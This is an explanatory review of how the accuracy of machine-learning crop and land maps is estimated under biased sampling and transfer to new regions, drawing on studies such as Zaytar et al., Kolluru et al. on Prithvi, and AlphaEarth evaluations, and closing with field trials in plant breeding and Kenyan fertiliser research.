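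Linnenbrink and colleagues tested the method on a simulated variable in the Iberian peninsula, using 100 training points in layouts from regular to strongly clustered. The estimates were reasonably reliable for every layout, and W explained at least 60% of the variation in their error. In a second test, on European biomass, W explained only 28%, and the method overestimated accuracy for strongly clustered samples. Its developers suggest that differences in the predictors, which geographical distance does not capture, may also contribute to the error. The method also requires the area of use to be specified in advance, so an agency that extends a map into a new province has to repeat the evaluation.

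In a May 2026 paper, Linnenbrink and colleagues re-ran the Amazon simulation with four layouts of training points, 100 times each. The points were scattered at random, missing from some areas, tightly clustered, or entirely outside the area to be mapped. Distance matching gave reliable estimates for the first three layouts. Random folds were suitable for the random scatter but understated the error when the points were clustered, and blocks overstated it when the points were spread out.

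Distance-matched splits and block splits both understated the error when the model mapped a new region. The error estimates were more accurate when the team counted only land inside the model's area of applicability, where the inputs resemble the training data.

Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, explain why no split can solve this last case. A split can only reproduce distances that occur among the labels. If all the labels come from one cluster, no two are far enough apart to represent a prediction on another continent. If they come from a few clusters, some are far enough apart, but there are too few independent examples to show how errors vary at that distance. Global datasets often have this problem because their labels are concentrated in Europe and North America and, within those continents, around heavily studied sites.

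Two of the three researchers behind the 2026 re-run had helped to develop distance matching, so their support for it is unsurprising. They nevertheless agree with Wadoux and colleagues that only a probability sample, with test sites drawn at random from the whole map, gives an unbiased estimate. The two groups still disagree about the best substitute when no such sample exists. *Navigating Challenges in Spatial Machine Learning*, a review by Nowosad, Bonannella and colleagues (2026), leaves open whether folds should match distances on the ground or differences between the model's inputs.

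### Six ways of collecting biased labels

*Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*, a Microsoft study by Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues (November 2026), tested both kinds of matching on crop maps of five European regions: Goriška in Slovenia, Osnabrück in Germany, and Hérault, Vaucluse and Bouches-du-Rhône in France. Farmers there declare the crop on each parcel when they claim EU subsidies. The team treated these declarations as correct, which gave it 18,104 to 59,241 labelled parcels per region. The model had to distinguish each region's most common crop from all the others. That crop was silage maize in Osnabrück and grapevines in the other four regions.

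The team then simulated field campaigns that collect only some of the labels. It found six collection practices in survey guidelines and earlier studies, and turned each into a rule that made some parcels more likely to be selected. Each simulated campaign used one rule to select 1,000 parcels. The team trained five models on these parcels by random cross-validation and recorded the macro-F1. It then scored the same five models on 5,000 parcels with known crops, drawn at random from the region. A real agency could not measure the gap between the two scores.

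The team ran each rule at six strengths. The table gives the largest average gap for each rule. A positive gap means cross-validation overstated the model's performance.

| Rule | Parcels more likely to receive a label | Gap in macro-F1, lowest to highest region |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Close to a road | −0.020 to +0.007 |
| Settlement | Close to homes or villages | −0.009 to +0.012 |
| Elevation | On low ground | +0.008 to +0.115 |
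| Slope | On gentle slopes | +0.022 to +0.112 |
| Pilot region | In one group of districts | +0.011 to +0.171 |
| Parcel size | Large | +0.031 to +0.198 |

Roadside collection made almost no difference in any of the five regions. A biased sample produces a gap only if the model performs differently on the parcels the collectors miss. Roadside parcels in these regions were apparently about as easy to classify as the rest, while small parcels were harder. The region mattered as much as the rule. In Osnabrück, no rule produced a gap larger than 0.031, but the parcel-size rule produced one of 0.198 in Goriška.

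### Prediction-powered inference

Zaytar and colleagues tried to recover the true score with a weighted form of prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines a model's own predictions on unlabelled data with a correction from labelled data. Macro-F1 depends on how often three events occur for each crop: the model names the crop correctly, names it wrongly, or misses it. The method estimates the frequency of each event over the whole region:

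frequency = (1/M) Σ g(x_j) + Σ w_i × [h_i − g(x_i)] / Σ w_i

The first sum runs over M unlabelled parcels drawn at random from the region. For each parcel, g is the model's probability for the event. For example, if the model labels a parcel "vineyard" with 80% confidence, g is 0.8 when the event is a correct "vineyard" label and 0.2 when the event is a wrong one. The average of g is a first estimate, which will be off if the model is overconfident.

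The second part measures that error on the labelled parcels. Here, h is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so h − g is the difference between what happened and what the model's probability implied. The importance weight w_i is (1 − q)/q, where q is a second classifier's estimate of the probability that the parcel comes from the labelled sample rather than the region at large.

Suppose the model's probabilities imply that it correctly identifies vineyards on 55% of the region's parcels. The labelled sample has 90 lowland parcels with a weight of 1 and 10 hill parcels with a weight of 9, so each group has half of the total weight. On the lowland parcels, the probabilities are accurate on average. On the hill parcels, they imply that the model correctly identifies vineyards on 50% of parcels, but the labels show that it does so on only 30%. The weighted correction is half of this −20-point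 difference, which lowers the estimate from 55% to 45%. Without weights, the correction would have been only −2 points. The drawback of weighting is that changing a single hill label now moves the estimate by 5 points.

Like importance weighting in general, the method can fail if there is concept shift between the labelled parcels and the rest of the region.

### How close each method came

For each region, the next table gives the average error of each estimate under the rule that produced the largest gap there. This was the pilot-region rule in Vaucluse and Bouches-du-Rhône and the parcel-size rule in the other three. The weights and one version of distance matching used embeddings, lists of 64 numbers that summarise the satellite record of a place.

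| Method | Vaucluse | Goriška | Bouches-du-Rhône | Hérault | Osnabrück |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cross-validation | +0.170 | +0.192 | +0.111 | +0.119 | +0.026 |
| Random 5 km blocks | +0.166 | +0.181 | +0.031 | +0.115 | +0.010 |
| Distance matching on the ground | +0.158 | +0.186 | −0.035 | +0.118 | +0.024 |
| Distance matching by embeddings | +0.140 | +0.144 | −0.080 | +0.110 | −0.023 |
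| Importance-weighted cross-validation | +0.067 | +0.058 | −0.032 | +0.010 | +0.004 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference | +0.065 | +0.065 | +0.048 | +0.002 | +0.001 |

Block splits still overstated macro-F1 by as much as 0.18, and distance matching did little better on the three largest gaps. Both methods only rearrange existing labels, so if a campaign has labelled mostly large parcels, every possible split tests the model mostly on large parcels. Distance matching had an easier task in the Amazon simulations, because their layouts differed in where the points lay, not in which kind of land the collectors avoided.

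Weighted prediction-powered inference cut the largest error to 0.07. Importance-weighted cross-validation, which uses the same weights but leaves out the first sum, did almost as well, so most of the improvement came from the weights.

The improvement is smaller for a single campaign than for the average of many. Errors of +0.1 and −0.1 in two campaigns average to zero, but an agency that runs only one campaign is still off by 0.1. Across all rules and regions, the new method reduced the average bias from 0.053 to 0.016, while the typical error of a single run fell only from 0.057 to 0.040. Under Osnabrück's worst rule, where the original gap was small, the new method raised the typical error from 0.027 to 0.037. Its 95% intervals contained the true score in 89% of runs.

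When the team based the weights on the factor collectors had actually used to choose parcels, such as parcel size, the typical error rose to 0.061, slightly worse than with no correction. These weights separated labelled from unlabelled parcels more sharply, but they gave most of the total weight to very few labels. Under the worst selection rules, the effective sample size averaged between 10 and 34 of the 1,000 labels, compared with 48 to 95 for weights based on embeddings. Even the exact selection probabilities, which no real agency would have, gave a typical error of 0.043.

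### Helmet cameras in Kenya

Zaytar and colleagues also applied the method to three Kenyan datasets. The largest correction was for 2,478 labels from helmet-mounted cameras. Each roadside photograph supplied two labels about 20 metres apart, "crop" for the field in view and "non-crop" for the camera's position, so every non-crop label was a point on a road. The model had to separate cropland from everything else in an area of one degree by one degree, 44% of which is covered by trees.

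Random cross-validation gave a macro-F1 of 0.93, and cross-validation with 5 km blocks gave 0.76. Prediction-powered inference gave 0.61, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.82. The direction of the change is credible because a model that learned to tell fields from roads was trained on few examples of forest. The direction was also the same in all 30 repetitions of the analysis.

The size of the change is much less certain, because the effective sample size was 20 and half of the total weight fell on 8 labels. The weights also overcorrected, giving trees and shrubs 89% of the weight when they cover 63% of the area, and grassland less than 1% when it covers 20%. For the other two datasets, one from a stratified survey and one from an app used while walking around fields, the corrections were small and their intervals included zero.

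The Kenyan result is consistent with the tiny roadside gaps in Europe because the two datasets differ in what they covered. The European simulations compared crops with other crops, and the favoured parcels near roads included both kinds. In the helmet data, the collection method produced almost no labels for one whole category, land that is neither field nor road.

### Where the true accuracy is known

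Researchers can make this comparison only where they have the correct value for every part of the map. The Amazon and European biomass studies used existing maps as the truth, but those maps were themselves estimates. De Bruin and colleagues acknowledge that such maps smooth out some natural variation, so models trained on them tend to be more accurate than models trained on field measurements. They expect each method to be biased in the same direction in the field but could not test this.

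The crop registers are closer to real observations, but they exist where farming is already well documented. Zaytar and colleagues chose regions where they expected large gaps, so the typical gap elsewhere in Europe may be smaller. Their parcels were larger than smallholder fields, and their model had only two classes. They also applied one collection rule at a time, whereas a real campaign may favour parcels that are large, flat and near a road. Every parcel in their simulations had at least a small chance of selection, but real collectors may never reach some districts.

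An agency with a complete register can calculate its map's accuracy directly, so these methods are needed only in places without one, such as western Kenya. Nobody yet knows whether 0.93, 0.76 or 0.61 is closest to the map's true accuracy there. Finding out would require checking a random sample of sites across the whole area, including the forest.

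## Experiments that train a model in one region and test it in another

In a transfer experiment, researchers train a model on labels from one region and score it on labels from another. Because they have labels for both regions, they can measure the loss of accuracy directly. In the 1970s, American researchers tried to reuse the satellite signatures of wheat in new regions. Some researchers now test plant-disease apps in a similar way, training on laboratory photographs and scoring on photographs from fields. In most of the recent experiments on crop maps and yield forecasts, accuracy fell, in some cases barely and in others so far that the model failed completely.

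### The released Prithvi model at 37 sites

Kolluru and colleagues tested the released Prithvi-EO-2.0 crop model as an outside agency would use it, without further training. They ran it on 37 sites in 12 countries in North America, South America and Europe. Each site was a continuous scene of about 600 to 30,000 square kilometres. Twelve of the sites are in the United States, but no site repeated the combination of region, farming system and season in the model's American training data.

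The team scored the model against four regional crop maps after matching the maps' classes to the model's 13. It excluded land whose class had no match, so the scores leave out some of the land a user would have to map.

| Region | Reference map | Sites | Mean accuracy | Mean macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Cropland Data Layer | 12 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| South America | MapBiomas | 7 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
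| Canada | Annual Crop Inventory | 9 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Europe | EUCROPMAP | 9 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Accuracy also varied widely within regions. It was 0.84 at Kearney, Nebraska, 0.46 at Dimmitt, Texas, and 0.24 at Ravenna, Italy.

Kolluru and colleagues describe the result as a decline with distance from the training data. They rank South America as closer to the United States than Canada is, but give no separate measure of distance to support this. Europe ranks second on macro-F1 instead of last. They attribute this difference to the mix of classes, because a few land cover types dominate the Canadian scenes and raise accuracy there.

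### Same place, different dates

The model labels each pixel from three images taken weeks or months apart. A site in Europe differs from one in Nebraska in its soils, crops and fields, and the three images may also show the crops at different stages of growth. Comparing the model's results across regions cannot separate the effects of location from those of timing.

To isolate the effect of timing, the team assembled two sets of three images for each of eight sites, one from the growing season and one from outside it. Both sets covered the same place and year and used the same reference map. The table shows how each measure changed from the growing season to the off-season. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is explained below.

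| Site | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearney, Nebraska | 0.84 → 0.36 | 0.85 → 0.76 | 0.48 → 0.76 |
| Urbana, Illinois | 0.76 → 0.10 | 0.78 → 0.57 | 0.68 → 1.24 |
| Wichita Falls, Texas | 0.69 → 0.56 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 1.05 → 1.12 |
| Dimmitt, Texas | 0.46 → 0.23 | 0.57 → 0.52 | 1.26 → 1.36 |
| Santa Maria, Brazil | 0.69 → 0.43 | 0.75 → 0.62 | 0.77 → 1.09 |
| Giurgiu, Romania | 0.43 → 0.19 | 0.62 → 0.61 | 1.10 → 1.17 |
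| Thizy-les-Bourgs, France | 0.56 → 0.53 | 0.59 → 0.56 | 1.14 → 1.32 |
| Rainy River, Canada | 0.64 → 0.48 | 0.67 → 0.61 | 0.90 → 1.21 |

Accuracy fell at all eight sites, but least at Thizy-les-Bourgs and Wichita Falls, where the off-season dates were closest to the growing season. The loss was concentrated in crops, whose F1 scores dropped to 12% to 19% of their in-season values. Land-cover classes such as open water kept 66% to 93% of theirs, because a single image is often enough to recognise them.

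Badly timed images can therefore reduce performance as much as moving the model to another continent. It is less clear how much of the gap between the United States and Europe timing explains. Kolluru and colleagues attribute "part" of the gap to timing in their results and a "substantial part" in their discussion. With well-timed images, the two European sites in the table still averaged 0.50, compared with 0.69 for the four American ones. That difference of 0.19 is not much smaller than the overall gap of 0.24. Two sites are too few to determine how much of the gap each cause explains, but their results support "part" better than "substantial part".

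### Confidence after a shift

The team measured overconfidence with the expected calibration error. It sorted pixels into 15 bins by the model's confidence, and compared average confidence with the share of correct labels in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of pixels in bin b, and n is the total. At Kearney, the error was 0.004 in season, which is almost perfect calibration, and 0.401 off-season. The error was higher off-season at seven of the eight sites and barely changed at Thizy-les-Bourgs.

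Kolluru and colleagues also mapped the pixels that the model labelled wrongly with at least 50% confidence. Off-season, these pixels covered from 12% of the scene at Thizy-les-Bourgs to 51% at Kearney and Urbana. Accuracy at Thizy-les-Bourgs fell by only three points, so most of the confident errors there probably occurred in season too. The effect of season is clearer at Kearney, where the model labelled under 1% of the scene "other" in season but 39% off-season. Its mean confidence in those off-season "other" labels was 77%, and nearly all of them were wrong.

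For a second measure of uncertainty, the team ran the model 20 times with random parts of its final layers switched off, averaged the class probabilities, and calculated the entropy of the averages. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more classes. It rose off-season at all eight sites, and the team recommends using either entropy or the disagreement among several models instead of ordinary confidence.

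The table gives weaker support for that advice than the eight-out-of-eight result suggests. Mean confidence also fell at every site, although by too little to match the loss of accuracy. Entropy values are also hard to use alone. Kearney's off-season map was 36% accurate with an entropy of 0.76, while Wichita Falls's in-season map was 69% accurate with an entropy of 1.05. An agency that rejected the map with higher entropy would have kept the less accurate one. Entropy is more useful when the agency already has a reliable in-season value from the same place.

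### Repairs that needed no retraining

Choosing better image dates was the most effective fix. The team tried 818 combinations of three dates at 20 sites, varying the middle date and the gap between successive images. For dates within the growing season, mean accuracy rose from 0.49 with 15-day gaps to a peak of 0.60 with 75-day gaps, and it was close to that peak for gaps of 45 to 90 days. Gaps under 30 days lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Three images taken close together look nearly the same, so they show little of the seasonal change that distinguishes crops. The need for wider gaps limits maps made during the season, which cannot use images from later months.

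The best gap also depended on the crop. It was 75 days for maize and soybeans, 90 days for wheat and mixed farming, and 60 days at the two cotton and sorghum sites.

The team's other fix was to merge forest with wetlands, alfalfa with fallow land, and sorghum with "other", because the model often confused these pairs. Mean accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points and mean macro-F1 from 0.24 to 0.31. Merging classes cannot lower accuracy, because correct answers stay correct and confusing two merged classes no longer counts as an error. The team also chose the merges using the same 37 sites where it measured the gain, so the gain at new sites may be smaller.

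Merging classes raised Canada's mean accuracy from 0.46 to 0.65, close to the American sites' 0.67 after the same merges, but raised Europe's only from 0.40 to 0.44. Much of Canada's shortfall therefore came from confusion between a few pairs of classes, while most of Europe's had other causes. Kolluru and colleagues deny that the shorter class list sacrifices detail for accuracy, but it no longer distinguishes alfalfa fields from idle ones, which some users need to do.

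### Where transfer works

Models transfer best between places with similar crop calendars. Tong and Wang tested this with CropGlobe, a collection of about 300,000 labelled pixels from eight countries in 2023. They trained a small model, CropNet, that detects patterns across neighbouring dates and colour bands together. They also trained a version on altered data, shifting the image dates earlier or later, stretching or compressing the season, and changing the brightness.

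They compared CropNet with classifiers built on two pretrained models. AlphaEarth, from Google DeepMind, condenses a year of satellite, radar, climate and other records into 64 numbers for each 10-metre pixel. Presto is a smaller model pretrained on pixel time series. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Trained in → tested in | CropNet | CropNet, altered calendars | AlphaEarth | Presto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
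| France → Belgium | 98 | 98 | 97 | 96 |
| France → Netherlands | 96 | 96 | 93 | 91 |
| France → England | 95 | 96 | 94 | 86 |
| United States → France | 87 | 88 | 62 | 62 |
| France → north-east China | 80 | 83 | 40 | 52 |
| France → United States | 73 | 80 | 80 | 43 |
| United States → Queensland, Australia | 87 | 88 | 46 | 45 |
| United States → Argentina | 74 | 75 | 29 | 33 |
| France → Argentina | 71 | 77 | 28 | 43 |

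All the models transferred well between France and its neighbours. Altering the calendars helped most when the training data came from France. Moving the dates by up to 30 days accounted for most of the gain and raised accuracy in the United States from 73% to 79%.

Tong and Wang conclude that varied training data matter. They point out that American farms span more climates than French ones and that the altered calendars added little to American training data. The evidence is mixed. A model trained in France may do worse in the United States partly because American farmland is harder to classify. Both training sources were tested in Argentina, where the American data had a three-point advantage that altered calendars reversed. Even that comparison is rough, because the French data contain no sugarcane or cotton.

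In *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping*, Goyal, Sar and colleagues (2026) used five US counties with very different farming, in California, Illinois, Kansas, Mississippi and Nebraska. They trained a classifier on AlphaEarth embeddings from four counties to recognise alfalfa, maize, soybeans and winter wheat, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for every county. Mean macro-F1 was 0.83, compared with 0.36 to 0.45 for small sets of hand-designed features, such as the height and date of the greenness peak. With only one training county, AlphaEarth's score was 0.49. Some of the improvement from one training county to four may come from having more training fields, as well as more varied ones.

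Yield forecasts show a similar dependence on farming conditions. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Crop Yield Prediction*, Chakravarty (2026) divided more than 1,200 American counties into seven farm regions defined by the Department of Agriculture. One of the study's two models combined each county's weather records with those of neighbouring counties. It was trained on data from 2017–2021 and forecast yields for 2022, with official yields as labels.

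A model trained in the Heartland predicted soybean yields in the Northern Great Plains with a typical error of 7.7 bushels per acre, compared with 7.1 for a model trained locally. In the Prairie Gateway, a hot and semi-arid region, the Heartland model's error was 19.3 bushels per acre, compared with 11.7 for the local model. Several transferred models had a negative R².

Chakravarty suggests several reasons for the Prairie Gateway's difficulty, including irrigation. Farmers there water many of their fields, but the model's inputs record only the weather. A dry summer that would ruin a rain-fed field may do little harm to an irrigated one, so the same weather can lead to different yields. This would be concept shift caused by a missing variable. Chakravarty proposes adding irrigation data but did not test whether this would close the gap.

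### Whether larger pretrained models remove the problem

Developers pretrain geospatial foundation models on images from around the world partly in the hope of needing fewer local labels. Kolluru and colleagues tested the effect of a larger model by running Prithvi's predecessor on the same images. The predecessor has 100 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers), and the newer model has 600 million. The newer model was more accurate by 5.5 percentage points in the United States and 10.5 points in Europe, which shrank the gap between the two regions from about 29 points to 24. Size may not explain all of the improvement, because the developers also changed the pretraining method.

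Tong and Wang found that a large model can do worse than a small one. When trained in France and tested in the United States, CropNet, which has about one million parameters, was 73% accurate, while ResNet-50, a standard image model with about 24 million, was 61% accurate. Another large image model, ConvNeXt-Tiny, narrowly beat CropNet in north-east China but was less accurate on the other eight pairs.

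How well AlphaEarth works in a new region depends on the distance and the task. In the CropGlobe tests, it nearly matched CropNet near France, beat the ordinary version in the United States, and failed in the southern hemisphere. When Goyal and colleagues trained on AlphaEarth embeddings in the United States and tested on small farms in India, macro-F1 for maize, rice and wheat averaged 0.16. In one run, the classifier labelled 96% of the Indian fields "maize". A classifier using four simple measures of the greenness curve instead scored 0.47 but identified almost no rice.

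Timing may explain some of these failures. AlphaEarth's numbers summarise a calendar year, but summer crops south of the equator grow across the new year. Tong and Wang's six-month shift applied to CropNet's images but not to their AlphaEarth data, which came from the fixed 2023 layer. Similarly, farmers sowed the Indian crops in late 2020 and harvested them by April 2021, so the 2021 layer missed the first half of the season. But timing cannot be the only cause, because Presto received images from the same months as CropNet and its accuracy in the southern hemisphere was still only 33% to 45%.

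Ma, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting AlphaEarth*, found large losses in accuracy even within the American Corn Belt, where this difference in calendars does not arise. They predicted county yields from AlphaEarth's numbers and from conventional features based on Landsat images and weather records, using the same kind of model for both. They trained in the wetter east and tested in the drier west, then did the reverse. The table gives R² against official yields. The rows marked "local" come from a test that held out groups of counties by state and year.

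| Crop and test | AlphaEarth | Conventional features |
|---|---|---|
| Maize, local | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Maize, east → west | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| Maize, west → east | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Soybeans, local | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Soybeans, east → west | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Soybeans, west → east | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Soybeans, United States → Argentina | −2.13 | 0.27 |

The difference barely showed in the local scores, so a developer who tested only within the training region would have considered the two sets of features equivalent. The conventional features were not reliable in Argentina either. Their R² was 0.27 when six harvests were pooled, but ranged from −0.29 to 0.30 within single years.

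Ma and colleagues suggest that AlphaEarth's numbers contain too much information about location. During pretraining, the model had to reproduce elevation and gravity data and match Wikipedia articles about nearby places, all of which differ between regions. A yield model could then learn that certain places have high yields, much as the African biomass model could have relied on location. This explanation is plausible but untested. AlphaEarth did do better than the conventional features on some tasks, such as training a model in the west and using it to estimate how much farmland in eastern counties received little ploughing.

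Chakravarty's comparison shows why the drop in accuracy alone can mislead. The study trained the weather model and a second model that also used satellite images on three regions, then had both forecast soybean yields in the Heartland. The weather model was more accurate there, with an error of 9.8 bushels per acre compared with 11.6 for the satellite model. But its error was 59% higher than in its same-region forecast, while the satellite model's was 14% higher. The satellite model's accuracy dropped less because its same-region forecast was already worse.

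### How much local labels help

A few local labels can be more useful than a large foreign collection. Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier on AlphaEarth embeddings for up to 50 Indian fields of each crop and no American ones. Its macro-F1 was 0.64, and adding the American fields lowered it to 0.50. Across different features, directions of transfer and numbers of labels, training on local fields alone did at least as well as adding foreign fields in 27 of 30 comparisons. Without the local-only baseline, the researchers might have credited the American data with an improvement that came from the Indian labels.

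Chang, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern on five continents in *On the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Crop Type Mapping*. They collected 1,000 satellite images with crop labels from each of five regions and compared three pretrained models. The table gives average F1 for the best model, SSL4EO-S12, pretrained on Sentinel satellite images.

| Region tested | 4,000 foreign images | 10 local | 100 local | 900 local | 4,000 foreign + 900 local |
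|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Europe | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| North-east China | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| South Africa | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| South America | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.42 |

Training on foreign images gave higher scores than training on 10 local ones in three of the five regions. With 900 local images, adding the foreign ones lowered the score in every region and halved it in South America. Chang and colleagues attribute this to differences in field shapes and in how common each crop is. They recommend training on foreign data first and then fine-tuning (continuing the training) on local data alone. Their models were given images from only one date per place, which provide no seasonal curve, and scores might be higher with a full series of images.

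In *From Time-series Generation, Model Selection to Transfer Learning*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2025) recommend training a local model when about 3,000 labelled samples of each class are available in an area roughly 180 kilometres across. Models trained this way were about 94% to 95% accurate at distinguishing maize, soybeans and everything else at three American sites. When there are too few labels for stable training, the team recommends adapting an existing model. Both recommendations are based on experiments in the United States and Serbia.

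Fine-tuning worked across both similar and very different regions. A method that needs no local labels worked when each crop looked much the same in both places. It trains the model to recognise crops using internal features that can't be used to tell which region an image came from. If the same signal indicates a different crop in the new region, matching the features does not correct the labels the model assigns.

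### Errors in the reference maps

Many of these experiments score models against crop maps that themselves contain errors. EUCROPMAP's reported accuracy is about 80%. If that figure held at the European sites where Prithvi was tested, the model's 40% agreement with the map would mean its true accuracy was between 20% and 60%. It would be 20% if the model repeated all of the map's errors, and 60% if it was right wherever the map was wrong. Map errors could therefore account for much of the measured gap between Europe and the United States, or the true gap could be larger than measured.

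For the United States, Tong and Wang used a crop's labels only in states where the official map was more than 85% accurate for that crop. This made the labels more reliable, but it also removed places where the crop may be hard to recognise. AlphaEarth's American scores are also uncertain because its training data included land-cover records, and Goyal and colleagues did not check whether these overlapped with the Cropland Data Layer, which supplied their American labels.

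### Regions, not pixels

Millions of pixels from one region give a precise measurement of that region, but they say little about the next one. Suppose a team tests a model in k regions with m independent pixels in each. The variance of its mean accuracy is approximately:

variance = s_between² / k + s_within² / (k × m)

Here s_between is the standard deviation of true accuracy between regions, and s_within is the standard deviation of results for individual pixels within a region. Testing more pixels reduces only the term containing s_within. If accuracy varies between regions with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, testing in five regions gives a 95% margin of error of about 19 points either way, even with unlimited pixels. Testing in twenty regions reduces it to about 7 points. The calculation assumes randomly chosen regions, but researchers usually choose regions with good labels.

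In Goyal and colleagues' county test, AlphaEarth beat every set of hand-designed features in all five counties. Five counties are too few for a test that only counts wins to reach the usual 5% threshold, because if each result were a coin toss, the chance of all five agreeing in either direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. Prithvi's seasonal result is stronger by the same test, because accuracy fell in all eight pairs and the chance of eight coin tosses agreeing is below 1%. CropGlobe's nine transfers are not independent tests, since they all start from France or the United States. Chakravarty's forecasts cover seven regions but only one test year, 2022, and unusual weather that year could have affected all of them.

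Smallholder farming has the least evidence. CropGlobe includes no low-income countries, and its lowest maize yield, 5.1 tonnes per hectare in Argentina, is higher than on many African farms. Tong and Wang warn that thinner crops and intercropping could make it harder to transfer models to such farms. Kolluru and colleagues cite a 2026 test by Adjei in which pretrained features gave no advantage over simple ones when yield models were transferred between countries in sub-Saharan Africa.

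The Indian fields that Goyal and colleagues used averaged a quarter of a hectare. Of these fields, 94% were in Uttar Pradesh, and all the labels came from one season. The AlphaEarth numbers for each field were averages over a square of 2.56 hectares, about ten times the area of the average field. The test therefore combined a new country with small fields, a different calendar and signals mixed with those from neighbouring land, and it cannot show how much each contributed to the failure.

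## Field trials before release

The experiments on moving models between regions relied on existing labels. In a field trial, testers collect new results under the conditions in which people will use the product, ideally before anyone depends on it. Plant breeders do this routinely with new crop varieties. More recently, researchers have run similar trials of phone apps that diagnose plant disease, and in 2025 an Indian ministry used the results of such tests to decide which AI monsoon forecasts to send to farmers.

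### Where to test a crop variety

Breeders compare candidate varieties by growing them side by side at many locations over several years. The trials should represent the target population of environments, which *Identification of environment types and adaptation zones with self-organizing maps* defines as the likely future growing conditions on farms. The geneticist Comstock introduced this concept, according to *Tackling G × E × M interactions to close on-farm yield-gaps*. Each environment is a combination of a place, a season and a way of farming.

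Field trials can mislead if varieties rank differently in different environments and the trials don't match the mix of environments on farms. For example, a breeder who tests two wheat varieties mostly on irrigated land at a research station could choose the one that does worse on dry land, where most farms are.

| Environment | Share of trials | Share of farms | Yield of A (tonnes per hectare) | Yield of B (tonnes per hectare) |
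|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well watered, like the station | 80% | 30% | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Dry | 20% | 70% | 1.5 | 2.2 |

In the trials, variety A averages 5.1 tonnes per hectare and variety B averages 4.4, so the breeder would release A. Across the region's farms, A averages 2.85 and B averages 3.04. A is the better choice for the whole region only if more than about 41% of farms are well watered. Growing A on the watered farms and B on the dry ones would raise the average to 3.34, which is why breeders sometimes divide a region and select a variety for each part.

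Real crops change rank in this way. *Improving drought tolerance in maize* reports that breeding for efficient water use can raise yields in very dry places and reduce them in mild drought. Cooper, Powell and colleagues (2023), in *Extending the breeder's equation to take aim at the target population*, show how such reversals reduce the benefit of selection:

gain on farms = i × r_trial × r_match × σ

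Here i measures how strictly the breeder selects, and is about 1.4 when the breeder keeps the best fifth of the candidates. The term r_trial is the accuracy of the trials under their own conditions, r_match is the genetic correlation between performance in the trials and on farms, and σ is the spread of genetic merit among the candidates on farms.

When i is 1.4, r_trial is 0.8 and σ is 0.3 tonnes per hectare, selection raises farm yields by 0.34 tonnes per hectare if r_match is 1, and by 0.24 tonnes if it is 0.7. If r_match is −0.2, selection lowers farm yields by 0.07 tonnes per hectare, and more accurate trials would not prevent the loss. Cooper and colleagues note that breeders usually assume a strong match and rarely measure it.

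Researchers tested how well breeding trials represented farm conditions for 15 wheats in north-eastern Australia, where drought is a major reason that varieties rank differently in different environments. The trials covered 27 environments at a few locations, where researchers varied irrigation and nitrogen to create conditions from severe drought to ample water. A comparison set of 26 environments came from a wider range of places and years. The estimated correlation between results from the two sets was 0.70, so about 30% of the gain expected from the trials would not reach farms, even though the researchers had designed the trials to match the region.

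The season matters as well as the site. *Exploring genotype by environment interaction on cassava yield and yield related traits* compared variety rankings from each of 17 single-site, single-year trials in Nigeria with the rankings from all the trials combined. The correlation was 0.33 at Ibadan in 2018 and 0.68 there a year later. The 2018 trial measured the varieties well, but in conditions unlike those of the other trials. Its heritability, the share of the measured variation due to genetic differences, was 0.71, among the higher values in the set.

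*Field Phenotyping Strategies and Breeding for Adaptation of Rice to Drought* warns breeders against relying on research stations, where crops often receive water, and against discarding trials that did poorly because of drought. Dropping these trials as failed experiments removes data on the conditions that many farmers face.

Breeders routinely use the results of these trials to decide which candidates to keep, but the trials cannot include future seasons. Cooper and colleagues single out climate change as an urgent reason to check again whether the trial environments match those where the crop will be grown, because a changing climate may alter how often each kind of environment occurs.

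### Fertiliser trials in western Kenya

A trial moved from a research station to a farm is still unrepresentative if the farmer or the plot is unusual. In *Reconciling yield gains in agronomic trials with returns under African smallholder conditions*, Laajaj, Macours and colleagues (2020) studied this problem with 336 farmers in 48 villages in western Kenya. Researchers from the International Institute of Tropical Agriculture (IITA) supplied fertiliser packages for maize and soybeans. The farmers managed the plots themselves, with guidance.

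Laajaj and colleagues asked each community to nominate good, interested farmers, as is common in field trials. They then added a similar number of farmers drawn at random from village lists. This let the researchers compare the usual participants with ordinary households, and the trial plots with other land that the same farmers worked.

They adjusted the measured yield gains for four differences between the trials and ordinary farming:

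- Agronomists sometimes leave out failed crops or correct for plants that did not survive. If a farmer plants one hectare, loses a fifth of it to animals and harvests 2 tonnes from the rest, the yield is 2.5 tonnes per harvested hectare but only 2 tonnes per planted hectare.
- Farmers managed the trial plots better than their other plots, for example by controlling weeds.
- The soil and history of a trial plot may differ from those of other land.
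- Nominated farmers may have more skill or more assets than their neighbours.

After these adjustments, the gain from the soybean package was no longer distinguishable from zero, but the gain from the maize package remained high. Agronomists often allow for such differences with a rule of thumb, such as assuming that farmers can attain yields 5% to 30% below the potential. A fixed discount would have been too small for soybeans and might have been too large for maize.

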